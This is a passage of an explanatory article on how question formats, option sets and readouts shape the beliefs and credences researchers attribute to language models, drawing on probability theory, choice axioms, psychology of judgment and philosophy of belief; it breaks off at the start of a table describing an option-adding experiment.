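# How the choice of alternatives affects the credences and beliefs attributed to language models

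## What is measured when a language model is said to believe something

A large language model, the kind of neural network that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow. Besides counting a model's right answers, researchers often report that it believes a claim, or that it holds the claim with, say, 80% confidence. Such a report is a *belief attribution*, a claim about the model that a researcher infers from some measurement.

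A researcher may ask the model a yes/no question, offer it two answers or a longer list, let it reply in its own words, or train a second program to read its internal activity. These methods often give different results for the same model and claim, partly because they set the claim against different alternatives. For example, a model chooses between yes and no when asked "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" but between two cities when asked "Is it Canberra or Sydney?", so the resulting numbers need not match.

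### Full belief and credence

The encyclopedia article *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Philosophers call this all-or-nothing attitude full belief. A person can believe a claim, disbelieve it (believe its negation) or withhold judgement. But people are surer of some beliefs than others. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, Elizabeth Jackson believes both that she will go to the gym later, with a confidence of about 0.8, and that the sun will rise tomorrow, with a confidence very close to 1. A degree of confidence on this scale from 0 to 1 is called a *credence*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, being 80% confident of something means having a credence of 0.8 in it.

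Philosophers disagree about how belief and credence are related. On one view that Jackson describes, a belief is a credence above some threshold. Some philosophers set this threshold at 1, others set it lower, and others let it vary with what is at stake. Rival views treat credence as a belief about probability, or treat both attitudes as basic. The threshold problem also arises in research on language models, because anyone who takes a score of 0.66 to show that a model believes something has chosen a threshold, whether or not they state it.

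Belief and credence are both attitudes toward propositions, which are distinct from the sentences that express them. For example, the sentences "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" express the same proposition.

Nobody can observe a person's credence directly, so the traditional way to measure it is with a bet. On this method, someone who will pay at most 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains has a credence of 0.8 in rain. But the price also depends on how much the person dislikes risk or wants insurance against a bad outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* therefore treats betting prices as measurements of credence and not as the credence itself. Any number that a researcher takes from a language model is likewise distinct from any credence the model may have.

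### From token probabilities to propositions

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one over that vocabulary. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that these are the wrong kind of probability for a credence. They measure how likely a token is to come next in a text, whereas a credence measures how strongly someone believes a proposition. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a model may give much of its probability to "a", because writers often continue with "a planned city" or something similar, so a low probability for "Canberra" there does not indicate doubt that it is the capital.

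Every credence attributed to a model therefore needs a rule for deriving it from the probabilities the model gives to tokens. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, call such a rule a bridge principle and examine several candidates. An invented model, whose numbers here and below are all fictitious, will show how they differ. When a researcher asks it "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", the model gives a probability of 0.62 to the token "Yes", a total of 0.10 to equivalents such as "yes" and "sure", 0.18 to "No" and its equivalents, and 0.10 to everything else.

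The simplest principle equates the credence with the probability of "Yes", which makes it 0.62. That is arbitrary, since "sure" affirms the proposition just as well. Adding up all the affirmative tokens gives 0.72, but this is still too low if some of the leftover probability sits on tokens with no bearing on the question (Keeling and Street's examples are "triangle" and "Basingstoke"). The normalised principle divides by the affirmations and denials together:

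credence = 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80

Hofweber and colleagues arrive at the same ratio, assent divided by assent plus dissent, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They count whole phrases such as "I couldn't agree more" as well as single tokens, but for practical work they accept an approximation that uses only "yes" and "no".

Keeling and Street also reject the normalised version. "Probably", "perhaps" and "unsure" are relevant answers even though they neither affirm nor deny, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. Hofweber and colleagues would exclude such expressions. They analyse "I am quite sure that p" as an assent to p plus a comment on the speaker's own state, and treat the fit between comment and credence as a separate matter. This works less well for "unsure" on its own, which contains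 no assent. Another objection, which applies whether or not these expressions are counted, is that a model can give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", although both express the same proposition. The ratio also captures only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, so it would fail on a model able to lie. Using it also assumes that the model has credences to measure, which Keeling and Street consider plausible but unproven.

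### Four formats and their alternatives

The form of the question is the *elicitation format*, and the answers on offer are its *option set*.

In a yes/no question, the explicit alternatives are "yes" and "no". The rival capitals are implicit alternatives, all covered by "no". Normalisation makes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" sum to one within a single question, but nothing makes the probabilities consistent across separate questions. The invented model gives Canberra 0.80, but when the researcher asks "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" it gives Sydney 0.35, so the two probabilities sum to more than one.

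A two-option question states both candidate answers, as in "Which city is the capital of Australia? A. Canberra. B. Sydney." Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.72 to the token "A", 0.24 to "B" and 0.04 to other tokens, perhaps including the start of "Neither". The researcher discards the 0.04 and divides by 0.96, which leaves 0.75 for Canberra and 0.25 for Sydney. The division makes these two values sum to one, so no other city can receive any probability.

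A list with more *distractors* (the wrong answers in an option set) works the same way. With Melbourne and Perth added, the model gives Canberra 0.60, Sydney 0.20, Melbourne 0.15 and Perth 0.05. The shares must still sum to one across these four cities, so nowhere else in Australia can receive a share.

A free-text question does not list alternatives. "What is the capital of Australia?" allows any reply, so the implicit alternatives to the string "Canberra" include "Sydney" but also "It's Canberra", which gives the same answer in different words. The probabilities of all complete replies sum to one, but they are probabilities of strings. Getting a probability for each city requires grouping the replies by meaning and adding up the probabilities in each group.

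### Five ways to take the number

After choosing the format, the researcher must still choose a *readout*, the method of getting a number out of the model. Li, He and Li (2026) observe in *Beyond Calibration* that a language model has no single probability for an answer.

The figures for the first three formats above are *first-token probabilities*, the probabilities the model assigns to possible first tokens of its reply. Li and colleagues use a typical procedure. They take the hundred most likely tokens, add up the probabilities of those that match each label ("yes" or "no", ignoring spaces and capitalization, or an option letter), and rescale the totals to sum to one. They also record the combined total before rescaling, which shows how much of the model's probability went to the labels.

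Free-text answers usually run to several tokens, and the probability of the whole answer string is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If the invented model gives 0.50 to "Can" and then 0.96 to "berra", the string gets 0.50 × 0.96 = 0.48. Multiplication tends to give longer answers lower probabilities, so some researchers take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, here 0.69. The answer's probability also depends on the text before it. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) conditions the token probabilities on any reasoning the model wrote before answering, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, define the scoring context as the text that precedes the answer when the researcher reads its probability. In a related method, P(True), researchers show the model its own answer and treat the probability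 of the token "True" as the model's assessment of that answer, which turns the free-text question back into a yes/no one.

*Verbalized confidence* is a number that the model writes out to report its confidence in an answer. The invented model replies "Canberra, probability 0.95". Some prompts ask for words instead. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with a range of probabilities, so the confidence report has its own set of options. The probabilities a model writes for rival answers need not sum to one. Li and colleagues ask for the probabilities of "yes" and "no", then normalise them so that they do.

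The *share of repeated samples* comes from asking the same question many times. Out of 100 free-text replies, 66 name Canberra in some wording, 28 Sydney and 6 Melbourne, which gives 0.66. The share exceeds the 0.48 for the bare string because it also counts "It's Canberra" and the like. It depends on a setting called temperature, T, by which the software divides every logit before converting it:

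probability of token k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

where x_k is the token's logit and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Lower temperatures favour the leading answer. Halving T from 1 squares each probability before rescaling, so in the four-city list Canberra would rise from 0.60 to 0.36 / 0.425 = 0.85 with no change in the model itself. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice, though they see no established reason why even that share should track a credence.

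The last readout, a *truth probe*, doesn't require the model to answer a question. It is a classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations, the numbers passed between its layers, to separate true statements from false ones. Given "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the probe might return 0.91 or just "true". The false statements in its training set implicitly supply the alternatives. The probe scores the statements about Canberra and Sydney separately, so its scores for different cities need not sum to 1.

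| Format and readout | Explicit rivals to Canberra | Must the cities' numbers sum to one? | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, first token | none; only "no" | no | 0.80 |
| Two options, first token | Sydney | yes | 0.75 |
| List of four, first token | Sydney, Melbourne, Perth | yes | 0.60 |
| Free text, whole string | none | no; other wordings take a share | 0.48 |
| Free text, share of samples | none | yes, after sorting by meaning | 0.66 |
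| Free text, verbalized | none | no | 0.95 |
| Statement, truth probe | none | no | 0.91 |

With a cut-off of 0.7, four of these readings make Canberra something the model believes, and three do not.

### Log-odds, calibration and coherence

Researchers often compare two answers across option sets using their *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, measured in nats. For Canberra against Sydney, the two-option question gives ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10 nats. Canberra's probability is 0.15 lower with the list, but the log-odds are still ln(0.60 / 0.20) = 1.10 nats.

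*Calibration* is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model assigns a confidence of 0.80 to each of 100 answers and 72 are correct, it is overconfident by 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08. Measuring calibration requires many questions and does not show whether the model's confidence in Canberra is consistent with its confidence in Sydney.

That second property is *coherence*, the agreement of a set of probabilities with the axioms of probability. No probability may be negative, and the probabilities over a *partition*, a set of mutually exclusive answers of which exactly one is true, must sum to one. The probabilities of two mutually exclusive answers therefore cannot total more than one. If Australia has a single capital, the yes/no figures break this rule, since 0.80 + 0.35 = 1.15. Hofweber and colleagues regard coherence as a standard for credences, not as part of what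 credence is, so a violation does not show that the model has no credences. Jackson notes that people's credences can be incoherent too.

Other mismatches in the example are harder to judge. The two-option figure of 0.75 rests on the assumption that the capital is Canberra or Sydney, while the list figure of 0.60 allows for two more cities. TypeSafe, which develops a model called Jev that returns probabilities instead of text, distinguishes choice questions, which are relative to their options, from yes/no questions, which are absolute. Li and colleagues cite this distinction and address it in their own test by stating in every prompt that exactly one of three labels applies, so the yes/no and choice probabilities for a label should match. When a question about Canberra includes no such statement and two formats disagree, it is unclear whether the model has contradicted itself or the researcher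 has asked it two different things.

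## What probability theory and philosophy require when the alternatives change

The invented model gave Canberra 0.75 in the two-option question and 0.60 in the list of four cities. These figures are consistent under probability theory if both are *conditional credences* that come from a single set of underlying credences. A conditional credence is the credence someone has in a claim on the supposition that another claim is true.

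### Forced choices as conditional credences

A question that offers only Canberra and Sydney invites the answerer to suppose that the capital is one of the two. Let S be the proposition that one of the answers in the option set is true. By the standard definition of conditional probability,

P(A given S) = P(A and S) / P(S)

If A is in the option set, A cannot be true without S being true, so the numerator is just P(A). If no two options can be true together, P(S) is the sum of their credences. The formula becomes

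P(A given S) = P(A) / Σ P(B), summing over every option B in S

Maya, an invented person, has a credence of 0.60 in Canberra, 0.30 in Sydney, 0.05 in Melbourne and 0.05 in all other cities together. These four numbers determine what she should answer for every option set.

| Option set | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Another city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.05 | |
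| Canberra, Sydney | 0.67 | 0.33 | | |
| Canberra, Melbourne | 0.92 | | 0.08 | |
| Sydney, Melbourne | | 0.86 | 0.14 | |

Canberra leads Sydney by 2 to 1 (0.69 nats) in every list that contains both, because dividing two credences by the same total doesn't change their ratio. Sydney's score ranges from 0.30 to 0.86, and is highest when Melbourne is the only rival, even though Maya thinks Canberra is twice as likely as Sydney. A researcher who applied a cut-off of 0.7 to that list would attribute to her a belief she doesn't have.

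The difference affects how much Maya should pay for a bet. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the capital is Sydney and nothing if it is Melbourne, and the seller refunds the price if it is any other city. Maya should pay up to 86 cents for this ticket, but no more than 30 cents if there is no refund.

A forced choice measures the ratios between credences but not their sizes. Someone with credences of 0.02 in Canberra and 0.01 in Sydney would score 0.67 and 0.33, as would someone with credences of 0.60 and 0.30. To recover the credences, a researcher needs either a list that covers every possibility, for instance by including "another city", or a separate estimate for one of the options. If a yes/no question gives 0.60 for Canberra, the 2-to-1 ratio implies 0.30 for Sydney, and a yes/no question about Sydney should give the same value.

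The invented model fails this check. Its yes/no answers were 0.80 for Canberra and 0.35 for Sydney, a ratio of 2.3 to 1, but its two-option answer had a ratio of 3 to 1. A change of supposition can alter the size of the numbers but not their ratio, so the mismatch in ratios is a real inconsistency, unlike the difference between 0.75 and 0.60.

The yes/no answers also add up to 1.15. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes the fault in such sums with a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. Stated probabilities fit some probability measure exactly when nobody can construct a Dutch book against them. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that is guaranteed to lose money for whoever stated the probabilities. Here, a bettor sells the model a one-dollar ticket on each city at the model's prices, collects $1.15 and pays out at most $1. Andrews measures incoherence by the guaranteed profit per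 dollar of total stake, which is 0.15 / 2 = 0.075 in this case. Nobody could profit in this way from the 0.75 and the 0.60, because 0.75 is the price of a ticket with a refund.

### What the conditional reading assumes

The options have to exclude one another. Suppose a list offers "Canberra" and "a city other than Sydney", and Maya's credences in these are 0.60 and 0.70. Canberra is itself a city other than Sydney, so her credence that at least one option is true is 0.70. Given that at least one is true, her credence is 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86 in "Canberra" and 1 in "a city other than Sydney". Scores that must sum to one cannot match both of these conditional credences. Dividing her original credences by their sum, 1.30, gives 0.46 and 0.54, which match neither.

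The simple formula also requires that the list carry no evidence about the answer, meaning that the writer was equally likely to offer it whichever of its options is true. A reader who knows a quiz writer's habits can learn something from the choice of options. Suppose a writer offers the pair Canberra and Sydney half the time when the capital is Canberra, because Sydney is a tempting mistake, but only a tenth of the time when the capital is Sydney. By Bayes' theorem, Maya should multiply her odds of 2 to 1 for Canberra by 0.5 / 0.1, which gives 10 to 1 and raises her credence in Canberra from 0.67 to 0.91. Another list might carry different evidence and justify different odds. So when a ratio changes from one list to another, the answerer may be incoherent or may have drawn a sensible inference from the list.

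Offered only Sydney and Melbourne, Maya has a credence of 0.65 that neither is right, and she may object to the question or pick at random instead of supposing that one of them is right. If her credence in each were zero, the formula would divide by zero. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi avoided this problem by taking conditional probabilities as basic. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) presents his *conditional probability spaces* as giving each option set its own probability measure, with a chain rule linking the measures of nested sets. Someone certain that the capital is Canberra can therefore still have a definite credence in Sydney on the supposition that the capital is Sydney or Melbourne.

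Finally, the score has to express a credence, not a decision. A person who wants to be right as often as possible will answer "Canberra" every time it is listed, so its share of her repeated answers is 1. A low sampling temperature has a similar but milder effect. At T = 0.5, odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1 in every list, so odds can be constant across lists and still be wrong.

### Luce's choice axiom

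Economists and psychologists who study choice know the constant ratio as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA, the condition that adding a third option leaves the ratio of the first two options' probabilities unchanged. It follows from an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in the 1950s. In the notation of Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, the axiom is

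p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A)

Here A is a set of options, B is a smaller set within A, and a is an option in B. The term p(a, A) is the probability of choosing a from A, and p(B, A) is the probability that the option chosen from A is in B. The probability of choosing Canberra from all four options must equal the probability of choosing either Canberra or Sydney from the four, times the probability of choosing Canberra when only those two are offered. Maya's numbers satisfy this, since 0.90 × 0.667 = 0.60.

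To derive IIA, apply the axiom to two options a and b that are both in B:

p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A)

p(b, A) = p(b, B) × p(B, A)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels p(B, A) and leaves

p(a, A) / p(b, A) = p(a, B) / p(b, B)

The ratio is the same in the longer and shorter lists. If B contains only a and b, it is also the ratio in the two-option question.

The derivation also works in reverse. Cross-multiplying gives p(a, B) × p(b, A) = p(a, A) × p(b, B). Summing both sides over every b in B turns p(b, A) into p(B, A) and p(b, B) into 1, so p(a, B) = p(a, A) / p(B, A). This is the conditional credence formula that began this section's argument, with choice probabilities in place of credences. Yang and Brandenburger extend the equivalence to infinite option sets. They show that, if the overlap of any two overlapping option sets is also an option set, a random choice rule satisfies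 a general form of IIA exactly when it is one of Rényi's conditional probability spaces.

Luce showed that if every option has some chance of being chosen, the axiom holds exactly when each option a has a fixed number α(a) such that

p(a, A) = exp(α(a)) / Σ exp(α(b)), summing over every b in A

Language models use the same formula, softmax, to turn logits into probabilities. If each answer's logit stayed fixed regardless of the other options, the normalised scores would automatically satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). But adding an option changes the prompt, which can change every logit. Researchers have measured this effect by adding options to two-option questions.

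Satisfying Luce's axiom is weak evidence that someone's answers express credences, although Luce called it a "canon of probabilistic rationality" in 1977. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that once some options may have zero probability, the axiom describes someone who keeps only the best options by some fixed preference and uses Luce's formula to break ties. For example, a person who always answers "Canberra" when it is an option, and "Sydney" when it isn't, satisfies the axiom.

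### When two options state the same proposition

IIA drew criticism almost immediately. Blavatskyy (2023) gives the best-known form of an objection that the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. A traveller chooses between a car and a blue bus, and the bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. The probability of taking the car should not change, and the two buses should evenly split the probability that the blue bus had. If the traveller was equally likely to choose the car or the blue bus at first, the car should stay at 1/2 and each bus should get 1/4. Luce's formula instead gives all three options equal weight, so adding the red bus lowers the car's probability to 1/3.

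Two wordings of one answer are like the two buses. Suppose a researcher offers Maya "Canberra" and "Sydney", then adds "the city of Canberra". The new option states the same proposition as the first, so her conditional credence in Canberra should stay at 0.67. She can divide it between the two wordings however she likes. If she divides it evenly, each wording gets 0.33, and the ratio of "Canberra" to "Sydney" falls from 2:1 to 1:1. This violates IIA without any mistake on her part.

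If she instead followed Luce's formula, giving each of the two wordings of Canberra a weight of 2 and Sydney a weight of 1, Canberra's total would rise to 4/5 without any new evidence. With three wordings of Sydney and only one of Canberra, Sydney's total would rise to 3/5.

Amos Tversky's *elimination by aspects*, a theory of choice from 1972, avoids this result. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) describe the procedure in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*. Each option is a set of features, or aspects, and each aspect has a weight. The chooser picks an aspect that only some of the remaining options have, with probability proportional to its weight, and discards every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option remains.

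Kohli and Jedidi work through Debreu's original example, which has two equally good recordings of a Beethoven symphony and one of a Debussy suite. The same steps apply to Maya. Give the aspect "names Canberra" a weight of 2, "names Sydney" a weight of 1, and the distinctive features of each Canberra wording a small weight ε. "Sydney" survives only if she picks its own aspect in the first round, so its probability is 1 / (3 + 2ε). As ε approaches zero, this probability approaches 1/3, its value before the researcher added the duplicate. If wording matters a little to her, say ε = 0.1, Sydney's probability falls to 0.31 and Canberra's total rises to 0.69.

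| Option | Before the duplicate | Luce's formula | Elimination by aspects, ε near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| "The city of Canberra" | | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| "Sydney" | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Total for Canberra | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

A duplicate can change which option ranks first. If Maya's conditional credences were 0.55 in Canberra and 0.45 in Sydney, splitting the 0.55 evenly between two wordings of Canberra would leave 0.275 for each, and "Sydney" would become her most probable answer. Anyone who recorded only the top option would wrongly conclude that she had changed her mind.

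Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, offer a rule that treats duplicates as one option. They define duplicates by behaviour, so two options are duplicates if swapping one for the other leaves the probabilities of all remaining options unchanged. This makes sense for buses, because buses of different colours are not duplicates for a traveller who cares about colour. But for factual answers, logic settles whether two options state the same proposition, so a person who treats two wordings of "Canberra" as rival answers has made a mistake.

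Their rule also handles partial overlap. For example, one airline might fly to two destinations, a rival only to the first and another rival only to the second. A traveller who doesn't care which destination or airline she gets picks a destination at random, then picks at random among the airlines that serve it. She takes the airline that serves both destinations with probability 3/4 when only one rival is available, whichever it is, and 1/2 when both are. Given the two probabilities of 3/4, Luce's formula would predict 3/5 when both rivals are available. A list that offers "Canberra", "Sydney" and "one of those two" has the same structure.

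Violating IIA in these ways need not expose anyone to a sure loss. Yang and Brandenburger prove that any random mixture of deterministic, consistent choosers meets a no-Dutch-book condition for choice. The bus traveller, who wants a bus on half of all days and a car on the others, is such a mixture. For answers to factual questions, coherence requires IIA to hold between propositions, after the researcher has merged the options that state the same proposition.

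### How people's judgments depart from the rules

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so people's errors are a sensible guide to the errors models might make, though models need not share them.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. In their theory each description A has a degree of *support*, s(A), which stands for the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A holds rather than B is

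P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

This resembles Luce's formula, with support as the weight. The difference lies in how support behaves when one description covers several cases. If A covers the same cases as "B or C" without naming them, then

s(A) ≤ s(B or C) = s(B) + s(C)

"Some other city" may thus have less support than Sydney, Melbourne and Perth have when someone lists them.

Suppose the only candidates are Canberra, with a support of 6, Sydney with 4, Melbourne with 3 and Perth with 2. Canberra's three rivals have a total support of 9 when they are named, but only 4 when they are described as "some other city". A person judging Canberra against "some other city" therefore gives it a probability of 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.60, but the same person gives it 6 / (6 + 9) = 0.40 against "Sydney, Melbourne or Perth". This is an example of the *unpacking effect*, in which listing the cases within the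 alternative lowers the hypothesis's judged probability, and listing the cases within the hypothesis raises it.

The theory also predicts that the probabilities people give to each city in separate questions will add up to more than one. If "some other city" has supports of 6, 7 and 8 in the questions about Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, each less than the total support its cities would have if they were named, then those three cities get probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. Together with Canberra's 0.60, these add up to 1.50. Within each question, the probabilities of the named city and "some other city" still sum to one. Tversky and Koehler report experiments that confirm this pattern. The excess was larger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies.

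In a list of named cities, none of the options is packed, so the supports stay at 6 and 4, and the odds of Canberra against Sydney stay at 3 to 2 no matter how many other cities are listed. On this theory, a person can be incoherent across separate yes/no questions and still satisfy IIA. Researchers have tested both additivity and unpacking on language models.

People's estimates also depend on how many alternatives they have in mind. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, found that estimates lean towards 1/n, where n is the number of exclusive possibilities people consider. If asked whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week, people tend to consider two possibilities and give an estimate near 1/2. If asked about the same event as whether the week's hottest day will be Sunday, they tend to consider seven and give an estimate near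 1/7. Spreading credence evenly is a reasonable response to total ignorance, but nobody can coherently do it over both sets of possibilities, because giving each of the seven days a probability of 1/2 would make the total 3.5. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found the same tendency towards a uniform distribution in the procedures that decision analysts use, where the analyst chooses the set of events.

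A simple model illustrates this pull by adding 70% of a person's own credence to 30% of 1/n. For Maya, it gives the following answers.

| Answer | Own credence | Separate yes/no questions, n = 2 | One list of four, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.360 | 0.285 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.110 |
| Another city | 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.110 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

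The yes/no column sums to 1.30 although nothing here depends on packed descriptions, so a sum above one cannot by itself tell a researcher which of the two effects is at work. The odds may. In the list of four, Canberra now leads Sydney by 1.74 to 1. If the list has only those two cities, the same model pulls 0.67 and 0.33 to 0.62 and 0.38, or 1.61 to 1. This form of pull breaks IIA, whereas support theory with named options preserves it. (A pull that shrank every log-odds by a fixed factor would preserve it as well, just as a higher temperature would.)

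Partition dependence has replicated fairly well. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated the 2003 experiments in a preregistered study of 603 American participants recruited online. They found support in most of the scenarios, though the effects were weaker than in the original, and called the replication mostly successful. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the effect persists when people can state a range instead of a single number, even though a range would let them express complete ignorance about an event.

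People also seem to handle suppositions by counting. *Partition-Edit-Count*, which Fox co-wrote, describes a procedure in which people divide the possibilities into events, remove those that the new information rules out, and report the fraction of the remaining events that match the one they are judging. Someone who did this with Canberra and Sydney would give each a probability of 1/2, whatever they had believed about the two cities. So even in people, a forced choice may not reveal conditional credences, and when it doesn't, the most likely error is a score too close to an even split.

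### Belief as an answer to a question

The requirements so far concern credences, which exist independently of the questions used to elicit them. Some philosophers hold that full belief, or knowledge, is relative to a question or a set of alternatives. If so, two attributions made relative to different questions or alternatives can differ and both be correct.

The semanticists Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof treat a question as a partition of the ways the world might be. In *The Partition Semantics of Questions, Syntactically*, Shan and ten Cate put two possible worlds in the same cell if the question has the same answer in both. "What is the capital of Australia?" has a cell for each city, while "Is it Canberra?" has two cells. One question entails another if settling the first also settles the second, so "What is the capital?" entails "Is it Canberra?" but not the reverse.

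Whether one question entails another can depend on what everyone in the conversation takes for granted. If they all accept that the capital is Canberra or Sydney, then "Is it Canberra?", "Is it Sydney?" and "Which of the two is it?" all divide the possibilities in the same way. The yes/no questions are equivalent to the two-option question only if everyone shares that assumption.

#### Knowing one thing rather than another

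Jonathan Schaffer argues in *Contrastive Knowledge* (2005) that knowledge relates a person, a proposition and a contrast, so that what someone knows is always that p rather than q. For example, someone who knows only that Australia's capital is inland knows that it is Canberra rather than Sydney, which is on the coast, but not that it is Canberra rather than Ballarat, which is also inland. On this view, the question of whether she knows that the capital is Canberra is incomplete without a contrast. Schaffer connects this to inquiry, because he thinks the point of saying that someone knows is to mark them as able to answer a question. His claim is about knowledge, and extending it to belief requires a further argument.

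A natural objection is that people carry what they know from one situation to another. If the woman wants to write to the Australian government, she has to choose among all cities, and knowing that the capital is Canberra rather than Sydney isn't enough for her to address the letter. A contrastivist can reply that the contrast for this decision is every other place she might send the letter, and that she does not know that the capital is Canberra rather than any of those. Schaffer also allows some knowledge to carry over between contrasts. Someone who knows that p rather than q, and that p rather than r, knows that p rather than either q or r.

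High credence does not follow that last rule. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.60 in Canberra and 0.05 in each of eight other cities. Her credence in Canberra should be 0.60 / 0.65 = 92% when the only alternative is one of those cities, but only 60% when all eight are included. Anyone who uses a credence threshold to determine contrastive belief must therefore give up the rule or set the threshold at 1.

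#### Beliefs that depend on the question

Seth Yalcin's *Belief as Question-Sensitive* (2018) makes belief relative to a partition. For each question a person can raise, their state of belief rules out some cells of the partition and leaves others open. They believe a proposition relative to a question if the proposition answers the question and is true in every cell they leave open.

Question-sensitive views of belief are motivated by the problem that people do not seem to believe everything their beliefs entail. In an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, William III of England believed in 1700 that England could avoid war with France. Avoiding war entails avoiding nuclear war, yet it is odd to say that he believed England could avoid a nuclear war. On a question-sensitive view, he lacked that belief because he had no way to raise the question. Similarly, in the capital example,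 someone who has never heard of Ballarat may believe that the capital is Canberra and have no view on whether it is Ballarat.

If beliefs are relative to questions, it is less clear how they guide action. One decision often draws on several questions, and the definition alone allows a person to believe "Canberra" relative to one partition and "Sydney" relative to another. The best reply is that each decision has its own question. Its cells group possible worlds by the differences that matter to which act would turn out best, and the person acts on their answers to that question. The view can also require a rational person's answer to a fine-grained question to agree with their answers to the coarser questions it entails. Question-sensitivity would then explain why a person can lack a belief under some questions, but it would not make conflicting beliefs rational. One weakness of the reply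 is that a theorist needs a way to tell which question a person is answering without relying on the behaviour that the theory is supposed to explain.

#### Belief as a best guess

Ben Holguín defends a more permissive view in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (2022). He argues that people believe what follows from their best guess about the question at hand, even if that guess has a probability well below one half.

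Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern, in *Good Guesses*, propose a way to compare guesses. A good guess balances being probably true against being informative. They measure a guess's informativeness by the proportion of the question's cells that it rules out, and its expected value is

value = P(guess) × J^(proportion of cells ruled out)

where J is a number of at least 1 that reflects how much the guesser cares about being informative. For Maya's four possibilities, "Canberra" has a probability of 0.60 and rules out three of the four cells, while "Canberra or Sydney" has a probability of 0.90 and rules out two. With J = 16 their values are 0.60 × 8 = 4.8 and 0.90 × 4 = 3.6, so she should guess "Canberra". With J = 2 they are 1.01 and 1.27, and the cautious answer wins.

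On Holguín's view, a person can believe different things under different questions without any change in credence. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.40 in Canberra, 0.30 in Sydney, 0.20 in Melbourne and 0.10 in other cities. Her best guess is Canberra if the question is "Which city is it?" and she has to name one, but it is no if the question is "Is it Canberra?", because her credence that it isn't is 0.60. She can therefore believe that it is Canberra relative to the first question and that it isn't Canberra relative to the second. With a belief threshold of 0.5, she would instead believe under both questions that it isn't Canberra.

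The objection about action is strongest here, since a person can't both post a letter to Canberra and not post it there. Defenders of the guessing view can answer that credence guides action. Her credence in Canberra is 0.40 under either question, and together with how good or bad the results of each act would be, it determines what she should do. Belief has a different role, which is to provide an answer when a question needs one. But beliefs of this kind explain much less of what people do than philosophers have usually expected.

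## Experiments that add options to a two-option question

Adding Melbourne and Perth to the two-option question left the invented model's odds of Canberra over Sydney at 3 to 1. Coherence requires this ratio to stay constant if the options are mutually exclusive and the list gives no evidence about the answer. In 2026, several researchers added options to lists or removed them to test whether real models keep the ratio constant.

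### The test on Jev

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) report the largest of these tests, which they ran in October 2026, in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They pre-registered their hypotheses, materials and analysis before making 299,463 calls to Jev, the TypeSafe model that returns probabilities instead of text.

Each call gave Jev a text, a question and a list of options. The texts were 2,000 short messages to sort by what the writer wanted and 500 news items to sort by topic. In a preliminary run with the full list of labels, Rajput and colleagues picked two labels for each text: the right one, A, and the wrong one with the highest probability, B. Their analysis of shifts uses only the 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, on which both labels got a probability of at least 0.05. It therefore provides no evidence about texts on which one label had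 almost all the probability.

In these experiments, Jev was asked to choose between A and B, then asked again with one more option. The table lists the five kinds of added option. In the invented examples, A is "card not arrived" and B is "delivery time for a new card".

| Added option | Invented example | Systematic shift in the log-odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|
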